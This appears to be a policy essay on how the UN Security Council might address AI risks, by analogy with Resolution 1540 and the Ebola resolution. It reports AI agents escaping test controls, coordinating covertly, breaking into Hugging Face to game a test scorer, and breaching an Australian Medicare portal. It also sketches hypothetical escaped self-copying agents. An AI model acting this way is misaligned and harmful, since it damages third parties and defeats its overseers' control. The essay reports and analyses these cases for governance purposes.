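While the control was in force, the weights of a covered model arguably met both conditions in the footnote, at least for the United States. Paragraph 3 would then have required the United States to make sure that developers accounted for the weights and protected them, and to control their export. Once the United States abandoned the control, the argument for that duty no longer held, although the weights and their capabilities had not changed.

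The effect on other countries depends on whose list counts, which the resolution leaves open. If a listing by any one state binds all states, Kenya acquired a duty to control model weights in January 2025 because of one US decision and lost it in May because of another. Few governments would accept that reading. If each state's duty follows its own list, a government can avoid the duty by listing nothing. The second reading fits the Committee's practice better, but under it Resolution 1540 covers model weights only where a government has chosen to control them.

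A chatbot's answers could also count as exports, because many export laws cover sending controlled technical data abroad, even by email. If a model hosted in one country sends such data to a user in another, it is unclear whether the exporter is the developer, the hosting company or the user. Export laws usually exempt information that is already public, and much of what a model has learned comes from public sources.

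### Proposals to extend the resolution

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the Council should broaden Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effects on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and include guidelines for governments. She accepts that the resolution already covers some AI systems as means of delivery, which it defines as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver such weapons. An autonomous drone built to spray a nerve agent would qualify. She also cites passages in two later resolutions, 2325 and 2663, but these only ask states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account.

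Her main legal argument is that dual-use technology seems to fall outside the resolution, because its provisions refer to items with the specific purpose of spreading weapons. This is true of means of delivery, but the resolution also covers related materials that "could be used" for weapons, provided they are on a relevant list. The gap is real, but governments could narrow it by changing their lists, without a new resolution.

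Punzi also suggests that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction, citing warnings that it could spread disinformation and destabilise politics. Defining the term that broadly would weaken the case for extending Resolution 1540. The Council was able to agree on the resolution partly because everyone knew what a chemical weapon was. If "weapon of mass destruction" also covered propaganda, many governments would suspect that the resolution was meant to control speech.

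Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, proposes either updating Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons, such as the autonomous drones reported in Libya, and deliberately sets aside AI's help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which is the part of the subject that fits Resolution 1540 best. Her proposal would also cover military systems that several permanent members are developing. Both options would face the same Council vote, but an update would also risk reopening a text that has survived for more than twenty years.

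UN officials have begun to discuss AI under Resolution 1540. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project with British universities and officials on how new technology affects the resolution's implementation. Participants at a June 2026 symposium discussed AI, autonomous systems and intangible transfers, such as sending technical data online. The UNODA unit that supports the resolution has also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled items. This work can help willing governments update their controls, but it cannot create new obligations for states.

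### How far models help non-experts

In October 2024, officials from five disarmament bodies met at the UN to discuss new technology and weapons of mass destruction. One concern was that chatbots might help terrorists find instructions for chemical weapons more easily, according to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024).

This is hard to test because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. The testers then compare how often each group succeeds.

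Early findings were fairly reassuring. In late 2023 OpenAI rated its models as low risk in this area, which, Punzi explains, meant that they offered information similar to what a search engine could provide. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans that teams prepared with a language model and those prepared with the internet alone. By summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with stricter safeguards as a precaution, though neither had proof that its model could give a novice decisive help.

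The research group Active Site then ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices in mid-2025. About 5 per cent of those with access to AI models completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. Chance could easily explain the difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped with parts of the work without helping more people complete all of it.

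That trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) found that leading systems could help users plan multi-step scientific tasks, though their performance was uneven, and that a system useful to a biologist might also lower barriers to harmful experiments. These findings justify precautions but do not establish that a model can already enable a layperson to make a weapon. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 without such proof, when no terrorist group had been found with a nuclear weapon.

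### An illustrative draft

The following text is an illustration, not a proposal that any government has made. It assumes a preamble that finds a threat to international peace and invokes Chapter VII. The Security Council:

- (a) "Decides that all States shall refrain from giving any non-State actor an AI model, computing power or technical help for making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;"
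- (b) "Decides that all States shall make it a serious criminal offence knowingly to use an AI model for those purposes, or to supply or adapt one for a person known to have them;"
- (c) "Decides that all States shall require a licence for the training and release of frontier AI models, and shall make each licence conditional on tests for dangerous capabilities and on protection of the model's weights;"
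- (d) "Decides that all States shall require developers to report serious AI incidents to a national authority within 72 hours, and shall notify the Committee of any incident that could seriously harm another State;"
- (e) "Decides to establish, for ten years, a Committee of all members of the Council, with a group of technical experts, to report on how States carry out this resolution."

| Clause | Counterpart in Resolution 1540 | Who would have to change | What outsiders could see |
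|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No support | Paragraph 1 | Governments that help armed groups | Very little without intelligence or leaks |
| (b) Criminal laws | Paragraph 2 | Parliaments that have no suitable law | Statutes and occasional trials |
| (c) Licensing, testing and security | Paragraph 3, loosely | Frontier developers and their regulators | Licences and published test results, but not the security of weights |
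| (d) Incident reporting | None | Developers and national authorities | Reports, and incidents that victims disclose |
| (e) Committee | Paragraph 4 | Ministries that would answer its questions | National reports and the Committee's tables |

### The weapons clauses

The ban on support and the criminal law clause would mostly restate existing duties. Their main benefit would be to make clear that providing computing power, giving access to a model and adapting one all count as support. The word "knowingly" protects a student who asks a chatbot about toxins for an essay and a company whose model a stranger misuses, but not someone who removes a model's safeguards and gives it to a group that has announced its plans.

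Neither clause restrains a permanent member's own developers or armed forces, so the pattern of earlier votes favours adoption. France has argued that AI spreads expertise in biological and chemical weapons. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, so the United States has at least accepted that the two subjects are connected. Russia wants states to decide on controls nationally, and these offences would fall under national criminal law. China could ask for a sentence protecting peaceful uses, and a sponsor could adapt the one in the preamble of Resolution 1540.

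Agreement would still take work. Global Issues reported tense talks over the technology wording in September's statement on terrorism. The United States might also object to any binding text that mentions AI, although a sponsor could present this resolution as a measure against weapons of mass destruction.

A more serious weakness is that the clauses might change very little. A country that already has a law against making biological weapons does not need a second one for people who use software to do it. The gap is in countries that never passed the first law. In 2016 the Committee had no record of such a law in 64 states, and repeating the order might not persuade them to pass one.

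### Licensing, testing and security

Paragraph 3 is only a rough model for the licensing clause, because it does not require a government to approve a product before a company develops it. The resolution's flexibility would also cause problems, because if each government could define "frontier" for itself, one country's licensing law could cover every large model while another's set a threshold so high that no company reached it.

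The clause would fall hardest on American and Chinese companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A clause that borrowed those requirements would demand less of American companies than licensing would. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world. But state laws do not commit the federal government, which has told the Council that it opposes global governance of AI.

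Among the other permanent members, France comes closest to supporting the clause, while Britain prefers the G20. Russia would object to being ordered to license, even if each state wrote its own rules, and China has not said it would accept binding duties on its developers.

A duty to protect weights from theft would have a better chance on its own. It resembles the physical protection that paragraph 3 already requires, and it would serve the interests of any government whose companies are ahead. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an outsider would have to inspect a company's data centres and internal systems to check what it reports about its security. Wasil and colleagues recall that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concern about companies' proprietary information, and AI developers have at least as much to protect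 from competitors.

### Incident reports and the Committee

Resolution 1540 calls for states to report on their laws and other measures, but it does not require them to report a theft of dangerous material or a failed attack. A closer model for incident reporting is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Its parties must notify other countries if an accident may affect them.

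The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the definition of an incident matters. California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, but the state said the break-in did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An international reporting duty with a similar gap could leave governments uninformed about the kind of event that brought AI back to the Council.

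It would be safer to define an incident by its effects, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, than by the size of the model. Even then, a country that sends no reports may have had no incidents or may be concealing them. Victims can sometimes report incidents themselves, as Hugging Face could have done after the attack, but people outside a company may not notice that a model has deceived its testers.

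The United States and China have accepted in principle that they should tell each other about some AI incidents, but they may not be willing to tell a Committee of fifteen governments. A report on an unrepaired software flaw could help another state exploit the flaw, and Russia would be one of the recipients. A sponsor could limit the reports to a short description and leave the technical details to private channels, but the Committee would then have less to analyse.

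The United States, which rejects new global bodies for AI, would object to the Committee, as would Russia, which already resists oversight by the 1540 experts. The draft's ten-year mandate would prevent a veto from closing the Committee early, but one member could still block its work if it decided by consensus. The existing 1540 Committee could handle just the weapons clauses. Its mandate runs until 2032, though it has vacancies and a review to finish.

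### Where the analogy breaks

Resolution 1540 complements the three weapons treaties, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, and the Council could rely on the definitions and inspectors that came with them. No treaty prohibits building a powerful AI model, and most governments would like their companies to build one. The Council would have to decide in the resolution itself what is dangerous, how to measure it and who should check.

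This objection is much weaker for the weapons clauses. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, so the Council would only be naming another way of obtaining them.

The term "non-State actor" causes a different problem. A company that trains a model under a government licence would be acting with a state's lawful authority and so fall outside the definition. This made sense in 2004, because hardly any government would license a private person to make nerve gas. If the same definition governed frontier AI, a government could exempt all its developers by licensing them. The licensing clause therefore refers to models and omits the term. Because it regulates lawful businesses, it is closer to aviation law than to a ban on terrorist weapons.

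States also build AI themselves or pay companies to do so. Resolution 1540's prohibitions did not cover states' own weapons programmes, and the permanent members would presumably demand the same exemption for military AI. But the same model can be used by both an army and a software company, so this exemption could cover much of frontier AI. Applying the security duty to everyone who holds the weights, including defence ministries, would partly address this problem. Paragraph 3 of the resolution is a precedent because it is not limited to non-State actors.

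Open-weight models differ most from the weapons covered by Resolution 1540. Customs officers can seize centrifuge parts and inspectors can watch a stock of nerve agent being destroyed, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Nicolini makes a similar point about AI models in general, which people can copy or leak across the world at very little cost. Controls would have to apply before release, and for the most dangerous models they would have to include a power to forbid publication.

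Such a power would divide the industry. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick (2026), a critic of such limits, reported that OpenAI and Google signed the letter after initially not doing so, and that Anthropic did not sign but denied wanting a ban. The dispute had started over competition from Chinese models, so if the Council told states to restrict open weights, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to protect American companies.

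### The compute threshold

A licensing law must define which models it covers. Training compute is an attractive criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only later. The American control of 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that.

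IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. He also said that reliance on a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A Council resolution adopted in 2026 with the same threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's new models that year.

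Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, though McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most others. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimates leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That figure may be right for the largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure makes it a poor guide to the frontier as a whole.

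Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Soon afterwards it would fall below the lower threshold as well. The Council has left the duties in Resolution 1540 unchanged since 2004, but a compute threshold would not stay useful nearly that long.

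The disclosure also matters for verification. Some proposed agreements would have inspectors monitor the largest computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model elsewhere. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train one, or might be already. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the largest ones could have used more. That reading is fair but only partly answers the concern, because a model does not have to be the largest to be dangerous.

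The Council could let the new Committee adjust the threshold, but under consensus one member could block any change. The Council could also rely on tests of what a model can do, which would track the danger more closely but would often be run only after training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

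Compute would work better as a first filter than as the legal definition of frontier AI. A resolution could require states to review any model above a low compute threshold and any smaller model that performs well on agreed tests. But the tests would need regular revision. Companies also usually keep their training figures secret, so a foreign government would have to take much of the information on trust.

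### Would developers move to lax states?

The best reply to these objections is that national rules are easy to evade. If only a few countries licensed frontier models, a developer could train in a country that did not, or a thief could store stolen weights there. A duty on every state would prevent both before those countries had an AI industry. Resolution 1540 similarly covered countries that had no weapons because they could serve as transit points. The duty would also cost most governments little at first, since a country with no developers would need a law and a small office.

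The reply is persuasive about computing centres. A country with cheap electricity and no AI law might attract them quickly, and a foreign company could train a model there without moving its researchers. But the reply is less persuasive about whole companies, which also need investors, specialists, advanced chips and access to customers. Governments can use those ties without the Council by regulating their companies' work abroad or setting conditions for selling a model at home.

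A universal duty might still leave some states lax. A government that wanted the business could pass a licensing law and approve every application, and the Council would need a new vote to punish it. The record of Resolution 1540 gives little reason to expect that a binding duty alone would prevent this. At present, the states that could do most to weaken the rules are those where the leading developers already work. If the United States and China first agreed on serious controls, the next problem would be developers moving to laxer states, and a Council resolution would be a sensible response.

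### The narrow version and the broad one

A narrow resolution would contain only the two weapons clauses and perhaps a duty to protect the weights of models that could give substantial help with such weapons. It would build on existing treaties and an existing committee. The Secretary-General also supports action on the subject. He told the Council in November 2026 that AI capabilities were within reach of non-state armed groups and could increase risks in the life sciences, Xinhua reported. The United States would be the main uncertainty. The resolution would be worth having if it led governments to put dangerous models on their control lists, because paragraph 3 has little effect on AI otherwise.

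A resolution limited to the two weapons clauses would not deal with loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, so neither clause would have applied to them. Clauses on licensing, testing and incident reporting could address that danger, which is the reason to want a broader resolution. But those clauses depend on definitions that do not yet exist and on restraint by the governments that hold the veto. They belong in an agreement between the leading AI states, which the Council could later extend to other states.

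The 1540 Committee could do part of the narrow work without a new resolution. During the review due in 2027, it could add AI models to the questions in its matrix and to its guide on export controls. But the committee decides by consensus, so a single member could block this.

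## Declaring an AI emergency a threat to peace, on the Ebola model

The weapons clauses of a resolution modelled on 1540 would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a permanent member would probably veto the broader clauses. The Council could instead follow Resolution 2177, its response to Ebola, by declaring a particular AI emergency a threat to international peace and asking for help, without ordering any state to act.

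That was possible in 2014 because Ebola was visibly killing people in several countries, the presidents of the worst affected countries had asked for help, WHO had advice ready for the Council to endorse, and nobody blamed a permanent member for the outbreak. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of whether an AI emergency would meet the same conditions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. Some agents got around those controls, exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company had not intended to release. The agents gained full control of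 one Hugging Face server, ran commands on dozens of others and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. The company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

METR, a research institute that studies the risks of AI models, then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely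 seemed to be trying to deceive people. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Stanciuc reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. She also mentions an earlier incident in May involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, a software distribution service, and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems during similar tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The July break-in was therefore unusual mainly for its size.

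### A government website in Australia

The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, so it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

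OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day of the French briefing on frontier AI. He had just told Sam Altman by phone that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government. The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other systems, at the health institute and departments in two Australian states. OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent more attacks, according to The Queenslander's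 *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

### The 2014 conditions applied

| Condition | Ebola, September 2014 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm across borders | More than 2,500 deaths | Damage to one company's systems | Intrusion into a foreign government's portal |
| Affected governments ask for help | Three presidents wrote to the Secretary-General | No known request | Complaint to the company |
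| Technical advice ready | WHO's temporary recommendations | Two reports about six weeks later | An email from OpenAI after 83 days |
| No permanent member to blame | Yes | No, the developer is American | No, the developer is American |

The Hugging Face break-in hardly counts as a cross-border incident. Hugging Face is an American company, so the main victim and the developer were in the same country. People worldwide use the platform, but it is hard to name a state that could have complained. The Australian breach did cross a border and involved a government, but it physically harmed nobody and left little for other states to help with.

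Future incidents could easily be worse on both counts. If AI agents disabled hospitals in several countries, the harm would be as visible as that of an epidemic, and governments would ask for help. The other two conditions depend on institutions and on where the developers are, and a more serious incident would not change either.

### Would either incident meet Article 39?

Article 39 gives the Council wide discretion, so it could probably have called either incident a threat to the peace, but the facts did not justify doing so. Nobody died, and no government came close to using force. States regularly break into one another's computers to spy, and the Council does not treat each intrusion as a threat to the peace. The agent that entered the Medicare portal did less damage than many of those operations, and nobody had told it to break in.

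The Council could instead base a finding on what might happen next. OpenAI called the July events a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The Council's remit includes prevention, but a finding based on future models would concern a whole technology rather than one emergency, and would invite the complaint that Russia made about the climate draft.

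A more specific danger is how governments might react to each other. Australia is an American ally, and it learned of the breach from the company responsible. If the agent had instead entered a defence ministry's network in Iran or China, and officials there had detected it in June, they might have spent the next 83 days assuming that American intelligence was behind it. Retaliation would have created a traditional threat to peace, even though the breach was an accident.

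The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to its findings of threats to peace. One workable test would require serious harm in more than one state, and either continuing spread or a real chance that governments will blame each other and respond with force. Ebola met that test in September 2014, but neither AI incident did.

### When the developer is in a permanent member

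Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member bring a situation to the Security Council's attention. Australia could therefore have asked for a meeting in September 2026 even though it had no seat on the Council, but there is no report that it did. Albanese complained to the company, and his government started a review that would consider law enforcement and new legislation. That was a reasonable choice for an ally, because a formal complaint to the Council would have looked like an accusation against Washington over something that no American official is known to have ordered.

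The United States was not necessarily responsible in law either. A company's conduct generally counts as a state's own only if the state directed or controlled it. In Britain's 1949 case against Albania, the International Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. American officials probably could not have known about the breach before OpenAI discovered it. That defence weakens with each incident, because a government that has read the July reports and lets similar tests continue can no longer call the next escape unforeseeable.

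Article 39 does not require the Council to find anyone at fault, but the Council may treat a government's refusal to act as the threat. In Resolution 748 of 1992, it determined that Libya's failure to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, and to respond fully to requests over the bombing of two airliners, was a threat to the peace. It could do the same if a government refused to make a company shut down dangerous AI agents. But the governments of the leading AI developers, unlike Libya, could veto such a resolution.

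Australia could have tried to avoid the veto by presenting the breach as a dispute with the United States and asking only for recommendations under Chapter VI. Article 27(3) would then have required the United States to abstain. But permanent members have rarely accepted that they are parties to a dispute under that article.

### No counterpart to WHO

In 2014 the Council did not have to write its own advice because it could rely on an existing system, the International Health Regulations. Under these rules, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The Director-General consults an expert committee before declaring an emergency, and the Director-General's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless extended.

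No international body can issue temporary recommendations on an AI emergency. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must remain "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), and its brief on the July incident appeared about two months after the break-in. That was fairly quick for a scientific body, but far too slow for a government deciding whether to disconnect its hospitals from the internet.

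The outside investigation was faster but depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated and whether the planned remedies were adequate. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. OpenAI says the first message on the board was posted on 12 May and that agents gained control of part of its research network on 19 July. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

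METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, and their findings were unflattering to it, so there is little reason to doubt them. But a government handling the next incident would most need to know what their agreement left out. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. That would help if it did not depend on each company's consent.

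National computer emergency teams fill part of the gap, because they already warn one another about software flaws. Their advice could have covered the weaknesses the agents exploited, but not how the agents were likely to behave, how many were running or whether OpenAI had really stopped them. Only OpenAI had most of that information. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but it took nine days to hear about the Medicare breach, as long as the prime minister's office did.

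### A militant group with an open-weight model

Suppose a militant group downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down hospital computers and power grids in three small neighbouring countries. Patients die, the group claims responsibility, and the attacks continue.

The three presidents would write to the Council, and an elected member from their region would request an emergency meeting. The presidents would want engineers, generators, replacement equipment and warnings about the flaws the group was using. They would probably also ask banks and internet companies not to cut their countries off, much as the Council asked airlines to keep flying in 2014. Other requests would concern the attackers, such as a request that companies that had rented computers to them preserve records.

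The Council would probably find a threat to peace within days, because it has treated international terrorism as one for decades. Resolution 1373 already requires states to help prevent terrorist acts by giving each other early warning. The finding would therefore add little on AI unless its text also described the misuse of advanced models as part of the threat.

The dispute would be over that description. If the model came from a Chinese developer, the United States might want the resolution to mention that, and China would refuse, as it did over the origin of COVID-19. If the developer were American, the two countries might swap positions. Russia might object to evidence that came mainly from Western companies, though the group's claim of responsibility would make that harder. A sensible sponsor would leave out the model's name to avoid these objections.

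The Council could not recall the model, even by a unanimous resolution. It could ask websites to take down the modified version and states to repair vulnerable systems, but the group would keep its copies. The emergency would end when the victims fixed their networks or the police found the attackers, and outside help could speed up both.

### Agents that escape from an American company

Suppose AI agents at an American company escape during training and copy themselves to rented computers in a dozen countries. The company shuts down its own machines, but the copies elsewhere keep spreading. Card payments fail in Brazil and Kenya, and a port in Indonesia stops working. The company does not know how many copies exist.

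Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia could ask for a meeting, and the United States could not veto a vote to put the subject on the agenda. The three countries would want the company's records to help them recognise and remove the copies. They would also want the United States to suspend work on the model and let independent experts confirm that the company had contained it. These requests would be much less welcome than those of 2014, because they would concern a company's trade secrets and a permanent member's regulation.

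The United States would probably answer that its agencies were handling the matter and that a Council finding would lead towards global governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the Council in 2025. An emergency might change that view, but it would also give his government a reason to resist a text that implied the United States was at fault.

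China would risk little by supporting the three countries, as long as the text created no rule for Chinese companies. Russia would have a harder choice. It would welcome criticism of Washington, but it has argued that states should set their own controls. torre.news' *Russia cautions against AI 'arms race'* quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky as saying at an earlier meeting that it was premature to raise AI at the Council, though he supported a UN-led role elsewhere. If the company were Chinese, Beijing would probably invoke domestic jurisdiction while Washington demanded records.

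A sponsor could insist on a vote, have the resolution vetoed and get a debate in the General Assembly. It could instead remove the company's name and the request for records. The resolution might then pass, but it would leave out what the affected states needed most.

The outcome could be different if the United States needed help too. Its agencies could not lawfully switch off computers in every other country, so they might want all governments to disconnect the infected machines at once. The Council can act quickly when a permanent member is the victim. It unanimously declared the attacks on New York and Washington a threat to international peace in Resolution 1368 on 12 September 2001, the day after they happened. An American request for help containing escaped agents could pass almost as fast, because the permanent member with the most to hide would be asking the Council to declare the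 threat.

The US government might still prefer private calls to publicly admitting that it had lost control, and it could start by using its new arrangement with China. But it would be hard to organise a dozen countries through private calls, especially if some of them distrusted the United States.

### What a finding without duties could do

A finding like the Council's in 2014 would draw ministers' attention and give diplomats an occasion to ask for pledges. Money would help poorer countries hire specialists and replace damaged equipment. Funding would probably matter less than it did for Ebola, since a software emergency needs no treatment centres or burial teams, though a long power failure would soon become expensive.

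Information would matter more, so the Council could ask governments and companies to report related incidents through a temporary channel, with a named office to receive them. The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how much time that could save. About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach and another 29 to send its email, and Australian officials took the last nine. A good reporting channel could have shortened the last 38 days, but not the first 54, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

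As in 2014, the finding would also make later action under Chapter VII easier. A permanent member might therefore oppose even a mild text for fear of the orders that could follow it.

A finding alone could not make a company hand over its records, delete a model or open its computers to inspectors, or make the company's government order any of this. Those measures are the most likely to help in the American example, so the finding would be useful mainly if the US government was already willing to cooperate. A finding would be more useful after the attack by militants, when most governments would want to help and would need coordination.

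### Militarising AI policy

Critics of the Ebola resolution worried about treating disease as a security matter, and the same worry applies to AI. Armies and intelligence agencies might take over work that belongs to civilian regulators and researchers, and classify the evidence that everyone else needs. Governments might also cite the threat to justify building more powerful models before their rivals do.

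However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, was investigating the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that the breach gave the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Australia could therefore use an intelligence agency to investigate and still leave the rules to parliament.

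The comparison with Ebola strengthens the objection in one way, because a resolution on AI would have no civilian organisation comparable to WHO to name. The agencies with the most staff and the best access to secrets would probably fill the gap. Giving a civilian body an emergency role beforehand would protect against this better than avoiding the word "threat".

Some governments might also fear that others would use a threat finding as an excuse for force, for example against a data centre. A finding does not authorise force by itself, and self-defence under Article 51 requires an armed attack. But after the arguments over Iraq in 2003, few states would be satisfied with an assurance of this in a speech, so the sponsor should put it in the resolution.

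### Stretching Article 39

The other objection is that if software can threaten international peace, almost anything can, and the Council's fifteen members could take over any subject by calling it dangerous. Overlap with the General Assembly under Article 12 would also matter more than it did in 2014, because the Assembly already has its own AI panel and Global Dialogue.

The Council could address much of this with a narrow finding that names one incident, describes the harm in particular countries and avoids any statement about AI in general. It could add that the Assembly's work should continue. It could also set a date for reviewing whether the emergency was over, which Resolution 2177 did not do.

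That would not satisfy a government that thinks Article 39 should cover only armed conflict, but the Council abandoned that reading long ago. It would also mean making no finding about incidents like those of 2026, even though they were alarming evidence of what the models could do. If the Council declared a threat over a breached statistics portal, governments would have less reason to take a later declaration seriously when agents disabled a hospital.
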